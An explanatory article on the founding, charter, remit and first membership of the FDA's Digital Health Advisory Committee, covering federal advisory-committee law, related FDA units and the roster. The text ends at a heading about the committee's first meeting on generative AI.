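# The FDA Digital Health Advisory Committee: founding, charter and mandate

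## How FDA took outside advice on digital health before 2023

The Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on digital health technologies. FDA uses that term for software, artificial intelligence (AI), wearables, remote monitoring, virtual reality and similar tools used in health care or medical research. FDA established the committee on 11 October 2023. According to *List of standing advisory committees*, a page of the online federal regulations (eCFR), the committee's function is to help the FDA Commissioner ensure that these technologies are safe and effective, whether a product stands alone, forms part of another medical product or works alongside one.

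By 2023, FDA had regulated medical software for decades and had long consulted outside experts on drugs and devices, but it had no standing committee on digital health.

### When software counts as a medical device

FDA's authority over software depends on what its maker intends it to do. Under US law, a product is broadly a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and if it does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action or metabolism, as a drug does. A device does not have to include hardware. Software that searches brain CT scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist is a device, while a hospital's scheduling and billing software is not.

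In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several software functions from the definition of a medical device, including administrative support, general encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, and the storage and display of data. It also removed some programs that offer recommendations to clinicians, provided that the clinician can check the basis for each recommendation and the program does not analyze medical images or signals. FDA therefore looks at software function by function. For example, it treats a watch's check for an irregular heart rhythm as a device function, but not the same watch's step counting as a fitness aid.

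People still disagree about how much FDA should regulate consumer digital health products. Two papers in the medical journal JAMA pointed to a possible need for more scrutiny of low-risk products, according to *Experts question need for more regulatory scrutiny of digital wellness devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In January 2026, FDA instead announced that it would let more digital products go on sale without its prior review, according to Radiology Business' *FDA picks radiologist to fill key AI-related role*.

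### Review before sale, monitoring after it

FDA oversees software that counts as a medical device in two stages. The first is premarket review, before the product goes on sale, and FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices. Many low-risk devices need no review. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer must supply evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device itself is safe and effective.

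Postmarket monitoring begins once patients are using the product. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. FDA can order a recall or, for some devices, further studies.

Software fits this sequence awkwardly because a developer can change it after FDA has authorized it, and because a program that did well on test data may do worse in a hospital with different patients or scanners. One response has been the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications and FDA reviews them in advance. FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in 2023, according to MedTech Dive.

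In 2026 FDA was revisiting its policy on how much evidence to demand at each stage. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) describes a program that exempts selected devices from certain premarket requirements while their manufacturers collect real-world data through Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people. In a discussion paper on devices with generative AI, FDA suggested a premarket competency test loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify. Devices would undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation, followed by monitoring in proportion to risk. Such questions concern a whole class of technology, and an agency might well want outside advice on them before any particular product arrives for review.

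### The rules for federal advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) governs how a federal agency may gather a group of outsiders and ask for their joint recommendation. Congress passed the law in 1972 amid a perception that some committees were duplicative, inefficient and poorly overseen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*. The current statute, reproduced in the Department of Commerce's *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2024), covers almost any committee, panel or task force that an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, unless all the members are federal employees.

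Before an agency can create an advisory committee without an order from Congress or the President, its head must consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which supervises advisory committees across the government. The agency head must also determine, on the formal record, that the committee would serve the public interest in connection with the agency's legal duties. The agency announces this determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. GSA's current rules, in eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), go further than the statute by requiring the agency to state in writing that the committee is essential to its business and that it cannot get the same information from another committee or elsewhere in the government. Those rules date from December 2025, so they did not apply to FDA in 2023.

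The agency must then file the committee's founding document, its charter, with the head of the agency and with the Senate and House committees that oversee the agency. The new committee may not meet or take any action until the charter is filed. The charter must state the committee's objectives and scope, its duties, the official to whom it reports, its estimated yearly cost in dollars and staff time, and how often it is likely to meet. Copies also go to GSA and the Library of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*.

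FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee is to perform. Congress wrote this standard for committees created by legislation, then told agency heads to follow it too where it applies. The law also calls for safeguards against undue influence from special interests and from the authority that appoints the members. It does not define balance further, but GSA's current rules direct agencies to consider which groups a committee's recommendations might affect and, for technical work, to include people with relevant qualifications and experience.

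The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register before each meeting. The statute requires only "timely" notice, but current federal regulations set a minimum of seven calendar days, with exceptions. Members of the public may attend meetings, appear before the committee or file written statements, subject to reasonable rules. The agency head can close part of a meeting on grounds listed in a separate open-government law, but must give the reasons in writing.

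A government employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls or approves every meeting and approves its agenda. The officer must attend the whole meeting and can adjourn it in the public interest. A committee of this kind therefore cannot meet or put a subject on its agenda without the agency's consent.

The public can inspect the committee's records, including transcripts, working papers, drafts and minutes, subject to the exemptions in freedom-of-information law. The chair certifies that the minutes are accurate.

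Finally, unless Congress has provided otherwise, the committee expires two years after it is established, and the agency must renew it before the end of each two-year term if it wants the committee to continue. Each renewal requires a new charter, and the committee may do nothing until the agency has filed it.

Under FACA, only the President or a federal officer can decide what action to take on a matter that an advisory committee has considered. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2025) describes committee recommendations as non-binding and says that the agency generally follows them, but gives no figures. The claim also fits a yes-or-no question about a single drug better than a day of open discussion about a technology, where it can be hard to tell what following the advice would mean.

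### Committees for products

In August 2026, the eCFR listed 30 FDA advisory committees, 28 of them older than DHAC. FDA organized most of the 30 by type of product. Its drug center has 17, nearly all for a field of medicine or a type of drug, such as cancer, psychiatry, infectious disease or anesthesia. Its center for biological products, which are medicines made from living sources, has one committee for vaccines, one for blood products, and one for cell, tissue and gene therapies.

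The Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) regulates medical devices at FDA. Its main committee, the Medical Devices Advisory Committee, dates from 1990 and evaluates data on the safety and effectiveness of marketed and investigational devices. It works through specialist panels, such as the Circulatory System Devices Panel, the Neurological Devices Panel and the Radiological Devices Panel, so FDA can get advice on a new heart valve from cardiologists and surgeons.

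Digital tools are harder to assign to a single committee. Suppose a company testing a drug for Parkinson's disease measures patients' tremor at home with a wrist sensor, where earlier trials relied on an examination in a clinic. The drug center's committee on neurological drugs could advise on whether the drug works, and a device panel could advise on whether the sensor is safe and accurate. It is less clear who should advise on whether the home readings, which have gaps whenever a patient takes the sensor off, are good evidence that the drug helps.

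FDA officials treat this as a separate question. At a public meeting covered in RAPS's *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*, they warned companies not to confuse clearing a device with validating an endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures, and told them to plan for missing data. If the company were testing a gene therapy instead of a drug, the same question about the same sensor would go to a third committee, in a different center. The three committees might give different answers, each reasonable for the products it covers.

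A few of the older committees had wider remits. The Science Board, which dates from 1992, advises FDA's leadership on complex technical issues and emerging science, and the committee on pharmaceutical science may consider any product that FDA regulates. CDRH also had a Patient Engagement Advisory Committee. FDA could lawfully have put a digital health question to one of them. The main difficulty was fit and expertise, because none had digital health as its stated function and much of the Science Board's remit concerns FDA's own research program.

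### The Digital Health Center of Excellence

FDA staff had already begun to work across product lines. On 22 September 2020 the agency launched the Digital Health Center of Excellence (DHCoE), a unit within CDRH. Scott Gottlieb, a previous Commissioner, had outlined such a center two years earlier (Gowda, 2020). Because DHCoE consists of agency staff, it is not an advisory committee and FACA does not apply to it.

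The first director of FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence was Bakul Patel, who had led the agency's work on digital health devices since 2010, according to ACRP's *FDA Announces Digital Health Center of Excellence* (2020). A month after the launch, Patel explained the plan to outsiders in a webinar, FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence Listening Session #1* (2020). He said that digital health expertise was scarce and that FDA wanted one place where its staff could find it. Manufacturers were also embedding digital tools in many other medical products that FDA regulates. Patel called the center "virtual" because it would connect CDRH's existing digital health group with people doing related work elsewhere in FDA. A steering committee would set the agenda within CDRH, and an internal advisory group would bring together the rest of the agency.

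FDA's *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence* lists the center's services, including policy support and staff training, device cybersecurity, AI and machine learning, research on regulatory methods, and help with product reviews. FDA's review teams, not the center, still decide whether a product may go on sale, and they can draw on the center's expertise.

The center's formal place in FDA had become clearer by 2023. FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* (2023), a staff manual entry that took effect on 8 August 2023, lists three divisions in the center, for policy, technology assessment and outreach. The center is part of CDRH's Office of Strategic Partnerships and Technology Innovation, which FDA enlarged into what MedTech Dive called a "super office", partly to raise the profile of digital health.

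Patel left before this happened. The center had an acting director by March 2022 (GovForum, 2022), and on 30 April Patel announced a departure from FDA after more than 13 years, RAPS reported. The next permanent director was Troy Tazbaz, a former executive at the software company Oracle (Citeline, *Former Oracle Exec Joins FDA*). Tazbaz led the center when FDA created DHAC and resigned in early 2025 after two years in the post.

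Rick Abramson, a radiologist whose appointment became public in February 2026, now leads the center. Radiology Business reported that Abramson had been chief medical officer of Annalise.ai, a company that sells AI for reading medical images, and had joined FDA in June 2025 as a consultant to the Commissioner's office. In September 2026, HHS, FDA's parent department, announced Jared Seehafer as the agency's first Deputy Commissioner for Technology and Artificial Intelligence.

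Before 2023, DHCoE sought outside views by less formal means than a committee, such as the October 2020 webinar. Of the five outside panelists, three came from trade groups for medical devices, consumer technology and digital therapeutics, one from the investment firm Rock Health and one from a patient organization. They mostly asked for clear and consistent regulation. Bill Evans of Rock Health added that small companies had found it harder to enter the market because they lacked the regulatory staff of large ones. DHCoE did not have to balance the panel as FACA requires of advisory committees. GSA's current rules expressly exclude listening sessions from the Act because agencies hold them to collect individual opinions, not a joint recommendation from the group.

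FDA also had a Network of Digital Health Experts, specialists whom DHCoE could consult on subjects such as AI, digital therapeutics and cybersecurity, before and after a product reached the market. According to the law firm BakerHostetler (2023), the experts discussed questions with the agency, which could check their résumés and conflict-of-interest statements internally. For a reviewer with a narrow technical problem, consulting the network was probably quicker than holding a public meeting. When FDA announced DHAC in October 2023, BakerHostetler found it unclear how the new committee and the network would divide the work.

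## The October 2023 announcement and FDA's reasons for it

FDA announced the committee on 11 October 2023, in a press release and at the MedTech Conference in Anaheim, California, which is run by AdvaMed, the device industry's trade association. Jeff Shuren, the director of CDRH, announced it at a town hall session and asked whether anyone in the audience wanted to volunteer for a seat. In the press release, FDA said the committee should be fully operational in 2024.

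The legal notice, FDA's *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Committee; Establishment* (2023), followed in the Federal Register on 12 October. It recorded the Commissioner's determination that the committee was in the public interest, as FACA requires, and set out the remit. FDA also opened a docket, a public file for written comments, and asked what the committee should discuss. On 22 February 2024, the agency added the committee to its list of standing committees through a rule, *Advisory Committee; Digital Health Advisory Committee; Addition to List of Standing Committees* (2024).

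### The reasons officials gave

Shuren's main argument at the town hall was that CDRH could not employ every kind of specialist it needed. "We're never going to have everything we need inside CDRH," he said, according to RAPS's *FDA launches Digital Health Advisory Committee to address cross-cutting issues*. CDRH had made the same case years earlier for a different program. In FDA's draft procedure *Network of Experts*, it counted more than 800 scientists, engineers and clinicians on its staff but still thought it unrealistic to expect them to cover every field. FDA was also recruiting digital health advisers with experience of modern software development, according to a DHCoE newsletter (FDA, 2024). Outside advisers can offer current experience of building digital health tools or using them with patients, which recruits gradually lose.

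Troy Tazbaz, then director of DHCoE, said in the press release that many digital health technologies were new and changing rapidly, so FDA had a duty to learn as much as possible about them while it worked out how to regulate them. Rapid change is a weaker argument for a committee than it looks, because committees are slow. Under CDRH's draft procedure, arranging an advisory panel takes about three months, and DHAC first met 13 months after the announcement. A committee might help FDA prepare for a general problem, but it could hardly keep up with each new product.

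In the press release, Shuren also cited access to care as a reason, calling health equity a strategic priority and digital tools critical to bringing care to people at home, at work, in cities and in rural areas. FDA added that advisers from varied backgrounds would help ensure that devices met the needs of diverse populations.

Commissioner Robert Califf made the connection to the committee's work more specific in January 2024 at CES, a consumer electronics trade show. He said that the standard assessment of any health care algorithm should include a search for bias, according to *FDA Commissioner Robert Califf on the agency’s new digital health committee* (Anderson, 2024). He included bias against rural patients as well as bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and warned that it could lead health systems to open clinics where profits were highest instead of where need was greatest. FDA may not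 have authority over the last example, since software for deciding where to open a clinic is probably not a medical device.

Six US senators thought equity should also affect who sat on the committee. In a letter to Califf published by the Office of Senator Markey (2023), they cited research on an algorithm that wrongly rated Black patients as needing less care than white patients, and on a chest X-ray tool that missed disease more often in underserved groups. They asked FDA to appoint at least one voting member with a background in civil rights, one with a background in medical ethics and one from a disability rights organization. They also wanted the committee to consult health care workers or their unions.

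Finally, FDA officials hoped the committee would improve their relations with industry. Tazbaz told the town hall that FDA and manufacturers needed more than a "transactional relationship" and that advisory committees could provide a continuing dialogue about shared objectives. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA to form advisory committee for digital health and AI*, he said a guidance document is "just a piece of paper" if the industry does not know what to do with it. Doug Kelly, CDRH's deputy director for science, said the agency was already "95% aligned with what everybody else wants" and that the remaining question was how to work together efficiently to reduce risk and cost and increase innovation.

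### Independent advice and alignment with industry

FDA says its advisory committees provide independent expert advice. The meaning of "alignment" determines whether a committee can do that while also bringing the agency closer to the companies it regulates.

If it means that companies understand FDA's requirements and FDA understands what companies can do, the two aims fit together well. A manufacturer might tell the committee that a proposed monitoring rule depends on data that hospitals refuse to share. Independent members could then judge whether that was true and whether another rule would work better.

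The aims conflict if alignment means agreeing on how much evidence is enough, because companies pay for the evidence and patients bear much of the risk when there is too little. Kelly's goals can also conflict, since closer monitoring may reduce risk but usually costs more. Independent advice is most valuable on questions where FDA and industry do not yet agree.

FDA's founding terms partly addressed the problem by giving industry representatives and outside experts separate roles. FDA (2023) sought industry nominees who were full-time employees of device manufacturers, or consultants and others with similar ties to industry. These representatives could speak but not vote. Voting outside experts would be special government employees, part-time advisers subject to federal conflict-of-interest law.

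The separation between industry representatives and voting members protects the committee less if it rarely votes. Shuren told the same town hall that FDA was moving away from votes on products. He said CDRH typically asked its advisers targeted questions and used their individual answers, because the final decision combined science with law and belonged to the agency. This is a reasonable way to explore a difficult subject, but when nobody votes, an industry representative can influence the discussion much as a voting member can, and FDA has more freedom to choose which comments to follow.

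Tazbaz and Kelly were also speaking to a room full of device companies, so they had good reason to emphasize cooperation. In the press release and the Federal Register notice, FDA referred to encouraging innovation but did not make alignment with industry one of the committee's duties. The aims therefore seem compatible on paper, as long as FDA treats industry's contribution as information and looks to the independent members for advice. FDA later tightened the rules. Its October 2025 *Charter of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* bars current employees of regulated companies from membership unless a statute requires an industry representative.

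### Why FDA acted in 2023

Thomas Maddox, a physician and one of the committee's first members, said in *What to know about FDA’s new Digital Health Advisory Committee* that the impetus for creating the committee in 2023 came mostly from "the recent explosion of AI in health care". He thought digital tools were already hard to regulate and that AI would add another level of complexity.

FDA reported in its January 2024 newsletter that it had added 171 devices to its public list of AI-enabled products. Maddox also described software that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Clinicians at Maddox's institution were accepting about 85% of the drafts. Maddox expected AI to go on to suggest causes of symptoms and ways to manage a condition, which would bring it much closer to the functions FDA regulates as devices.

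Maddox was giving a member's view, not FDA's official account. In October 2023, FDA listed AI first among the technologies but did not single it out as the reason for the committee. Still, FDA later devoted the committee's first two meetings to generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, and that choice fits Maddox's explanation.

### What FDA asked the committee to do

In the notice, FDA asked the committee to advise the Commissioner, or someone the Commissioner designates, on complex scientific and technical issues in digital health. The agency named these technologies as possible subjects:

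- Artificial intelligence and machine learning: software that makes predictions or recommendations or produces content, often by learning patterns from data.
- Augmented reality: digital images laid over the user's view of the real world, for example to guide a surgeon.
- Virtual reality: a simulated environment, usually seen through a headset, which a patient might use during pain treatment.
- Digital therapeutics: software that delivers a treatment, such as an app that provides behavioral therapy for insomnia.
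- Wearables: sensors that a person wears, such as a watch that records heart rhythm.
- Remote patient monitoring: equipment that sends readings from a patient's home to a clinician.
- Software: medical programs more generally, whether they work alone or control a physical device.

FDA also named issues that arise with many of these products. One is real-world data, which comes from sources such as medical records and insurance claims instead of conventional trials. Analysts use it to produce real-world evidence about a product's benefits and risks. Another is decentralized clinical trials, which take place partly or entirely away from the usual research site, often in participants' homes. The committee's remit also covers patient-generated data, cybersecurity, user experience, personalized medicine and interoperability, which is the ability of different systems to exchange and use data.

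Under this remit, FDA could ask one committee about both a tremor sensor in a drug trial and a similar sensor in a gene therapy trial. Shuren told the town hall that although CDRH was establishing the committee, "it's for the entire agency".

FDA also asked the committee to identify "risks, barriers, or unintended consequences" that could result from its own proposed or existing policies. For example, if FDA required a full new review each time a developer retrained an AI program, the rule might prevent some harmful updates but might also lead developers to leave an outdated program in use. Engineers and hospital staff could probably spot this effect sooner than the officials who wrote the rule.

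FDA was not waiting for the committee before writing AI policy. Shuren said the agency planned to issue several AI documents before the end of 2023, including final guidance on predetermined change control plans and a draft on managing products throughout their life cycle. On that timetable, FDA would have written much of its AI policy before the committee first met. The inclusion of existing policies was important because it meant the committee could still criticize them afterward.

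### The topics FDA put out for comment

FDA listed 15 possible topics in the notice and invited comments on them or suggestions for others in docket FDA-2023-N-3941 until 11 December 2023. Many of the topics repeated parts of the remit, such as digital therapeutics and interoperability. Others were closer to questions a committee could answer.

One of these was how to handle transparency and labeling for "opaque box" algorithms, whose workings users cannot see. For example, a hospital might buy a program that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Even if nobody can explain why the program flagged a particular patient, doctors could still learn from its label which patients the developer tested it on, how often it raises false alarms and where it performs badly. Advisers could help FDA decide which of these facts doctors need and would use.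 Transparency also affects which programs qualify for the Cures Act exemption for software that advises clinicians.

FDA also asked about managing bias, regulating AI-enabled devices and developing cloud-based software securely. Monitoring after sale appeared twice, once for digital health technologies in general and once as part of oversight across a product's whole life.

### Where a device panel's work ends

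Shuren said questions about particular products would stay with CDRH's existing panels, while the new committee would consider issues that span FDA's product centers. Califf later confirmed that DHAC would not approve individual products.

A program that marks possible lung cancers on CT scans, for example, also raises false alarms, which lead to further scans and sometimes to biopsies. FDA may want outside advice on whether the program finds enough cancers to justify those false alarms. That question would go to the Radiological Devices Panel, whose members can examine the company's study and judge how radiologists would use the program.

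Once the program is on sale, it may become less accurate after hospitals install new scanners. FDA needs to know who should check for such a decline, how often, and how large a drop should lead to a correction or recall. The same questions apply to an AI program that reads heart tracings or predicts sepsis, so they suit DHAC better than a panel of radiologists.

FDA needed help understanding how devices performed after sale. In the autumn of 2023, MiRa Jacobs, an acting assistant director of DHCoE, said the agency had considerable insight into devices before sale but much less of a "pulse" on their long-term performance. Medtech Insight's *Digital Health Roundup*, which reported the remarks, noted that most AI devices on the market were authorized after 2019, which left FDA little time to study how their performance changed.

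The dividing line is less clear when a company offers monitoring as part of its case for approval. If the cancer program's maker had tested it at only two hospitals, it might promise to track the program's accuracy at 50 more after launch. The radiology panel would then have to judge the monitoring plan to judge the product properly. Advice from DHAC on what makes such a plan adequate would help, but the panel would still have to apply that advice to this product.

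### The committee, DHCoE and the Network of Digital Health Experts

DHCoE's staff work on digital health every day, while DHAC's outside members meet only occasionally, but the two are close in practice. FDA hosts the committee's web page in DHCoE's section of its site and listed the committee's creation among DHCoE's activities in the January 2024 newsletter. FDA's *Panel Roster* (2024) for the first meeting lists DHCoE's director and deputy director among the FDA participants. These ties give the committee access to people who know the subject. They also mean that some of the staff responsible for digital health policy take part in the meetings where outsiders assess it.

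BakerHostetler asked how the committee would divide the work with the Network of Digital Health Experts. The Network is a specialized pool within a larger program that CDRH began in 2012 with three partner organizations. That program now has more than 100 partners, mostly professional societies, according to FDA's *Network of Experts Program*.

FDA's *Network of Digital Health Experts* explains that an FDA employee with a technical question can ask for a teleconference with suitable members of the pool. In its call for applicants, *Network of Experts in Digital Health (“NoDEx”)*, ISOQOL, a society for research on quality of life, told them to expect at most three invitations a year, each to a teleconference of no more than an hour. A conflict of interest did not exclude an expert from the pool, and FDA would not publish disclosures of such conflicts.

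FDA does not appear to have answered BakerHostetler directly, and its web pages on the committee and the Network do not mention each other. However, the rules of the wider program largely answer the question. FDA says the program does not request or accept opinions, policy advice or recommendations, which an advisory committee exists to provide. In the draft procedure, CDRH also told staff that the Network did not replace advisory panels. CDRH aimed to connect staff with experts within two weeks and to hear each expert individually. Hearing experts individually probably also keeps the calls outside FACA, as it does for listening sessions.

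Those rules do not cover how the two would coordinate. Their subjects overlap, and it can be hard to separate information from advice. An engineer who tells FDA staff which methods best detect when an AI program's accuracy declines is partly recommending what FDA should require. Under the draft procedure, notes from such a call stay confidential within CDRH unless they become part of the record for a regulatory decision. The committee could therefore debate the same question in public later without knowing what the engineer had said.

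## The founding terms and the first members

Under the 2023 terms, DHAC had nine core voting members, including the chair. The FDA Commissioner or a designee chose them from people knowledgeable about digital health, to serve for overlapping periods of up to four years. FDA set out these terms in its October 2023 notice and repeated them in February 2024, when it added the committee to its regulations.

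The original charter does not appear to be on FDA's website. The charter page shows only the version FDA filed in October 2025. FACA required the charter to state the expected yearly cost and number of meetings, but neither the notice nor the rule gives the figures FDA expected in 2023.

### Who could vote

FDA could, but did not have to, give one of the nine seats to a technically qualified person identified with consumer interests. A consortium of consumer organizations or other interested persons had to recommend the candidate. Under the notice, this member "serves as an individual", which suggests that the member votes on personal judgment rather than a consumer group's instructions. FDA's *Advisory Committee Membership Types* puts more weight on representation, describing a consumer representative as someone who presents the consumer perspective and acts as a link to consumer organizations.

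Other members from outside the government served as special government employees or as non-voting representatives. A financial interest in the subject of a meeting can disqualify a special government employee from taking part. FDA can waive the conflict if its need for the expert outweighs the risk. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, it granted 12 waivers across all its committees, for fewer than 3% of meeting participants, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*.

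A representative speaks for a group and shares its interests, so FDA's regulations, as reproduced by LegalFix, exempt non-voting representatives from the conflict rule for financial interests in the class they represent. The exemption depends on their having no vote, so it would not cover DHAC's consumer member. Representatives may vote only on procedural matters, such as approving minutes, according to LegalFix's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*. FindLaw's copy of the same regulation also bars them from presenting at the committee's hearings and from "unseemly advocacy". FDA expects an industry representative to speak for the affected industry as a whole, not for one company.

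Industry representatives joined DHAC only for particular meetings, and their number depended on the topic.

### A likely model for the terms

The 2023 terms closely resemble those of the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, which has advised FDA on medical devices and their use by patients since 2015. FDA filed a charter for that committee on 6 October 2023, the date on its notice establishing DHAC. The *Charter of the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee* also provides for nine core voting members, overlapping terms of up to four years, an optional consumer member and temporary industry representatives. FDA asked the patient committee to promote innovation, recognize risks or barriers and identify unintended consequences of FDA policy, and it gave DHAC nearly the same task for digital health.

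FDA probably used the older patient committee's terms as a template, although it has not said so. The shared number of seats is weak evidence, because 16 of CDRH's 18 device panels also had nine authorized positions in 2024. The shared wording about unintended consequences is stronger evidence, because only the patient committee's function mentions them among the 30 in the eCFR list.

FDA chose the patient committee's members for their knowledge of subjects such as patient experience and risk communication, whereas most of the fields it named for DHAC were technical. The patient committee's charter also lets FDA bring in members of other committees, normally no more than ten, as temporary voting members. FDA did not mention that power in the DHAC notice.

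FDA expected the patient committee to meet once or twice a year and to cost $73,794 annually, not counting staff. Its estimates for DHAC may have been different, despite the shared wording.

### The rule of February 2024

The February 2024 rule added DHAC to 21 CFR 14.100, the federal regulation that lists FDA's standing committees. FDA took no public comment and put the rule into effect immediately, explaining that it only added the committee's name and function to a list.

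FDA described the committee's work in two ways in that document. In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, it repeated the broad remit from the notice, including clinical trials, postmarket studies and the effects of FDA's own policies. The regulation, at 14.100(d)(6), has one sentence about helping the Commissioner ensure that digital health technologies are safe and effective. It does not mention that FDA had invited the committee to find fault with its policies.

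The patient committee's charter contains a short statement of scope, about ensuring that devices are safe and effective, and then a longer list of duties. FDA put the list into the regulations for that committee, but the sentence it used for DHAC looks much more like the statement of scope. If FDA drafted DHAC's charter with the same two parts, the narrow text may only reflect which paragraph it copied.

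The difference probably matters little in practice, since FDA decides what the committee discusses and most of the agency's questions about medical products concern safety or effectiveness. It is more debatable whether the regulation covers a wrist sensor that a drug company uses to measure tremor in a trial and never intends to sell. The regulation covers technologies intended for use as a medical product or alongside one, while the preamble expressly includes the use of digital tools in trials of medical products.

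The regulation also does not mention the nine seats, the length of terms or the consumer member, so FDA could change all of these in a new charter without amending the regulation, as it did in October 2025.

FDA listed DHAC under CDRH, even though Shuren had said the committee was for the entire agency. It could have listed the committee under the Commissioner's office, as it did the Science Board. The listing does not prevent the drug or biologics centers from seeking the committee's advice. But CDRH provided the first Designated Federal Officer, James Swink, and FDA recruited the industry representatives from the device industry. The founding terms gave companies that mainly make drugs no representative of their own, although they also use digital tools in their trials.

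### From 300 nominations to nine members

FDA set deadlines of 13 November 2023 for industry representatives, 27 November for the consumer member and 11 December for the other voting members, according to McGuireWoods' *FDA Establishes and Solicits Nominations for Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2023).

FDA received 300 nominations for DHAC in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, compared with seven for the Patient Engagement Advisory Committee. DHAC's nominations made up more than two-fifths of the 703 that FDA received for all its committees and panels.

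FDA counted 47 of the 300 nominees, or about 16%, as qualified and willing to serve, compared with about 80% for its other committees and panels. It did not explain the difference. Nominees had to confirm their willingness after FDA told them about the conflict-of-interest requirements, and Shuren had invited an audience of device companies to apply, so conflicts may have ruled out many nominees. FDA still had about five candidates for each of the nine seats, and it filled them all.

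When FDA announced the roster, it also gave the dates of the first meeting, set for November 2024. The members' terms began on 1 August 2024. The chair, Ami Bhatt, is a cardiologist who had been chief innovation officer of the American College of Cardiology, a professional society, since January 2022. Before that, Bhatt practiced at Massachusetts General Hospital and taught at Harvard Medical School, according to Walter in *Cardiologist to chair new FDA advisory committee focused on AI*.

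The fields and dates below come from FDA's *Roster of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, and the posts come from Fierce Healthcare's *FDA releases roster of digital health advisory committee*.

| Member | Post when FDA announced the roster | Fields listed by FDA | Term ends (31 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ami Bhatt (chair) | American College of Cardiology | Digital health; cardiology | 2028 |
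| Melissa Clarkson (consumer representative) | University of Kentucky | Biomedical informatics; patient advocacy | 2028 |
| Ray Dorsey | University of Rochester | Telemedicine; digital measures | 2027 |
| Joyce Ho | Emory University | Machine learning; chronic diseases | 2027 |
| Jessica Jackson | Therapy Is For Everyone, a psychology practice | Psychology; digital mental health | 2026 |
| Yaniv Kerem | Kaiser Permanente, a health system | Emergency medicine; clinical informatics | 2026 |
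| Thomas Maddox | Washington University in St. Louis | Healthcare innovation | 2028 |
| Chevon Rariy | Oncology Care Partners, a cancer care company | Digital health | 2028 |
| Laura Stanley | Montana State University | Digital health; human system integration | 2027 |

FDA staggered the terms by giving two members two years, three members three years and the rest four. Only five of the nine voting members held university posts, although Blum described the group as academic experts. Others worked in organizations that treat patients, and Maddox did both, as a professor and as vice president for digital products at the health system BJC HealthCare. Members from these organizations know what happens when a hospital tries to use a new tool, but their employers may have a stake in how FDA regulates it. Members can also change employers during a term, as Dorsey, Jackson and Rariy had all done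 by November 2025, according to FDA's *Panel Roster Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

### What the voting members covered thinly

The roster is strongest in clinical care and in putting digital tools to use. Five members are physicians, two of them cardiologists. Machine learning is listed as a field for only one member, Ho, which is limited coverage for a committee whose remit begins with AI. No member's listed fields include cybersecurity, augmented or virtual reality, genetics or interoperability.

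These labels are short, so they may understate what members know. "Digital measures" probably includes data from wearables, for example, and someone trained in informatics likely knows a good deal about how medical record systems exchange data. Cybersecurity is a clearer gap, because it is a separate specialty and none of the listed fields is closely related to it.

The fields also do not include civil rights or medical ethics, although six senators had asked FDA to include voting members from both. Clarkson's background in patient advocacy comes closest to what they requested.

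At an FDA listening session, public interest groups complained that many consumer seats on the agency's advisory committees were vacant or had gone to people with ties to academia, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*. They were not speaking about DHAC, but Clarkson, an academic with a background in patient advocacy, fits part of the description. FDA's criteria make such a choice likely, since a consumer representative must be able to analyze scientific data and understand research design. The criteria also call for active ties to a consumer or community organization, and the roster does not show whether Clarkson has any. Experience as a patient advocate seems useful on a digital health committee, though a patient group may care most about early access to a new device while a consumer group worries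 about its price or its use of personal data.

### The industry pool and temporary experts

Industry organizations chose their own representatives. Under FDA's *Request for Nominations of Individuals and Industry Organizations* (2023), organizations that expressed interest would receive a list of nominees and have 60 days to agree on a pool of people. The pool could include people who were not on the list. The Commissioner would choose only if the organizations selected nobody.

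The resulting pool had 18 people covering 14 subjects, with a primary representative and an alternate for each. FDA's *Industry Representative Pool for the Interests of the Medical Device Industry* shows that all 14 primary places went to employees of five large manufacturers: Abbott, Becton Dickinson, Boston Scientific, Johnson & Johnson and Medtronic. Smaller firms, investors and consultants appear only as alternates. This is an odd balance for digital health, where many products come from young software companies.

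Some assignments are also surprising. Andy Molnar, chief executive of the Digital Therapeutics Alliance, is an alternate for four subjects, none of which is digital therapeutics. HLTH's *FDA Taps DTx Alliance CEO Andy Molnar for Digital Health Committee* (2024) reported that he was committed to advocating for innovation and patient access. That is reasonable for an industry representative, whose job is to argue for the industry's interests.

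The pool includes specialists in cybersecurity, virtual reality and interoperability, none of which appear among the voting members' listed fields. If FDA brought a cybersecurity question to only the nine core members and the industry representative, the only listed specialist present might work for a device manufacturer. FDA can avoid this by inviting independent specialists for the day.

For the first meeting, which was about generative AI, FDA added eight temporary, nonvoting experts, including two professors of biomedical informatics and officials from the National Institutes of Health and the federal health IT office. FDA's *Panel Roster Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) lists only six of the nine core members, and Ho, the machine learning specialist, is not among them.

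## The first two meetings and the new charter of October 2025

DHAC has met twice, on 20 and 21 November 2024 and on 6 November 2025, and both times FDA asked about generative AI. Thirteen days before the second meeting, FDA filed a new charter with looser terms, which let the committee have as few as two voting members and go a year or more without meeting.

### Generative AI devices, November 2024

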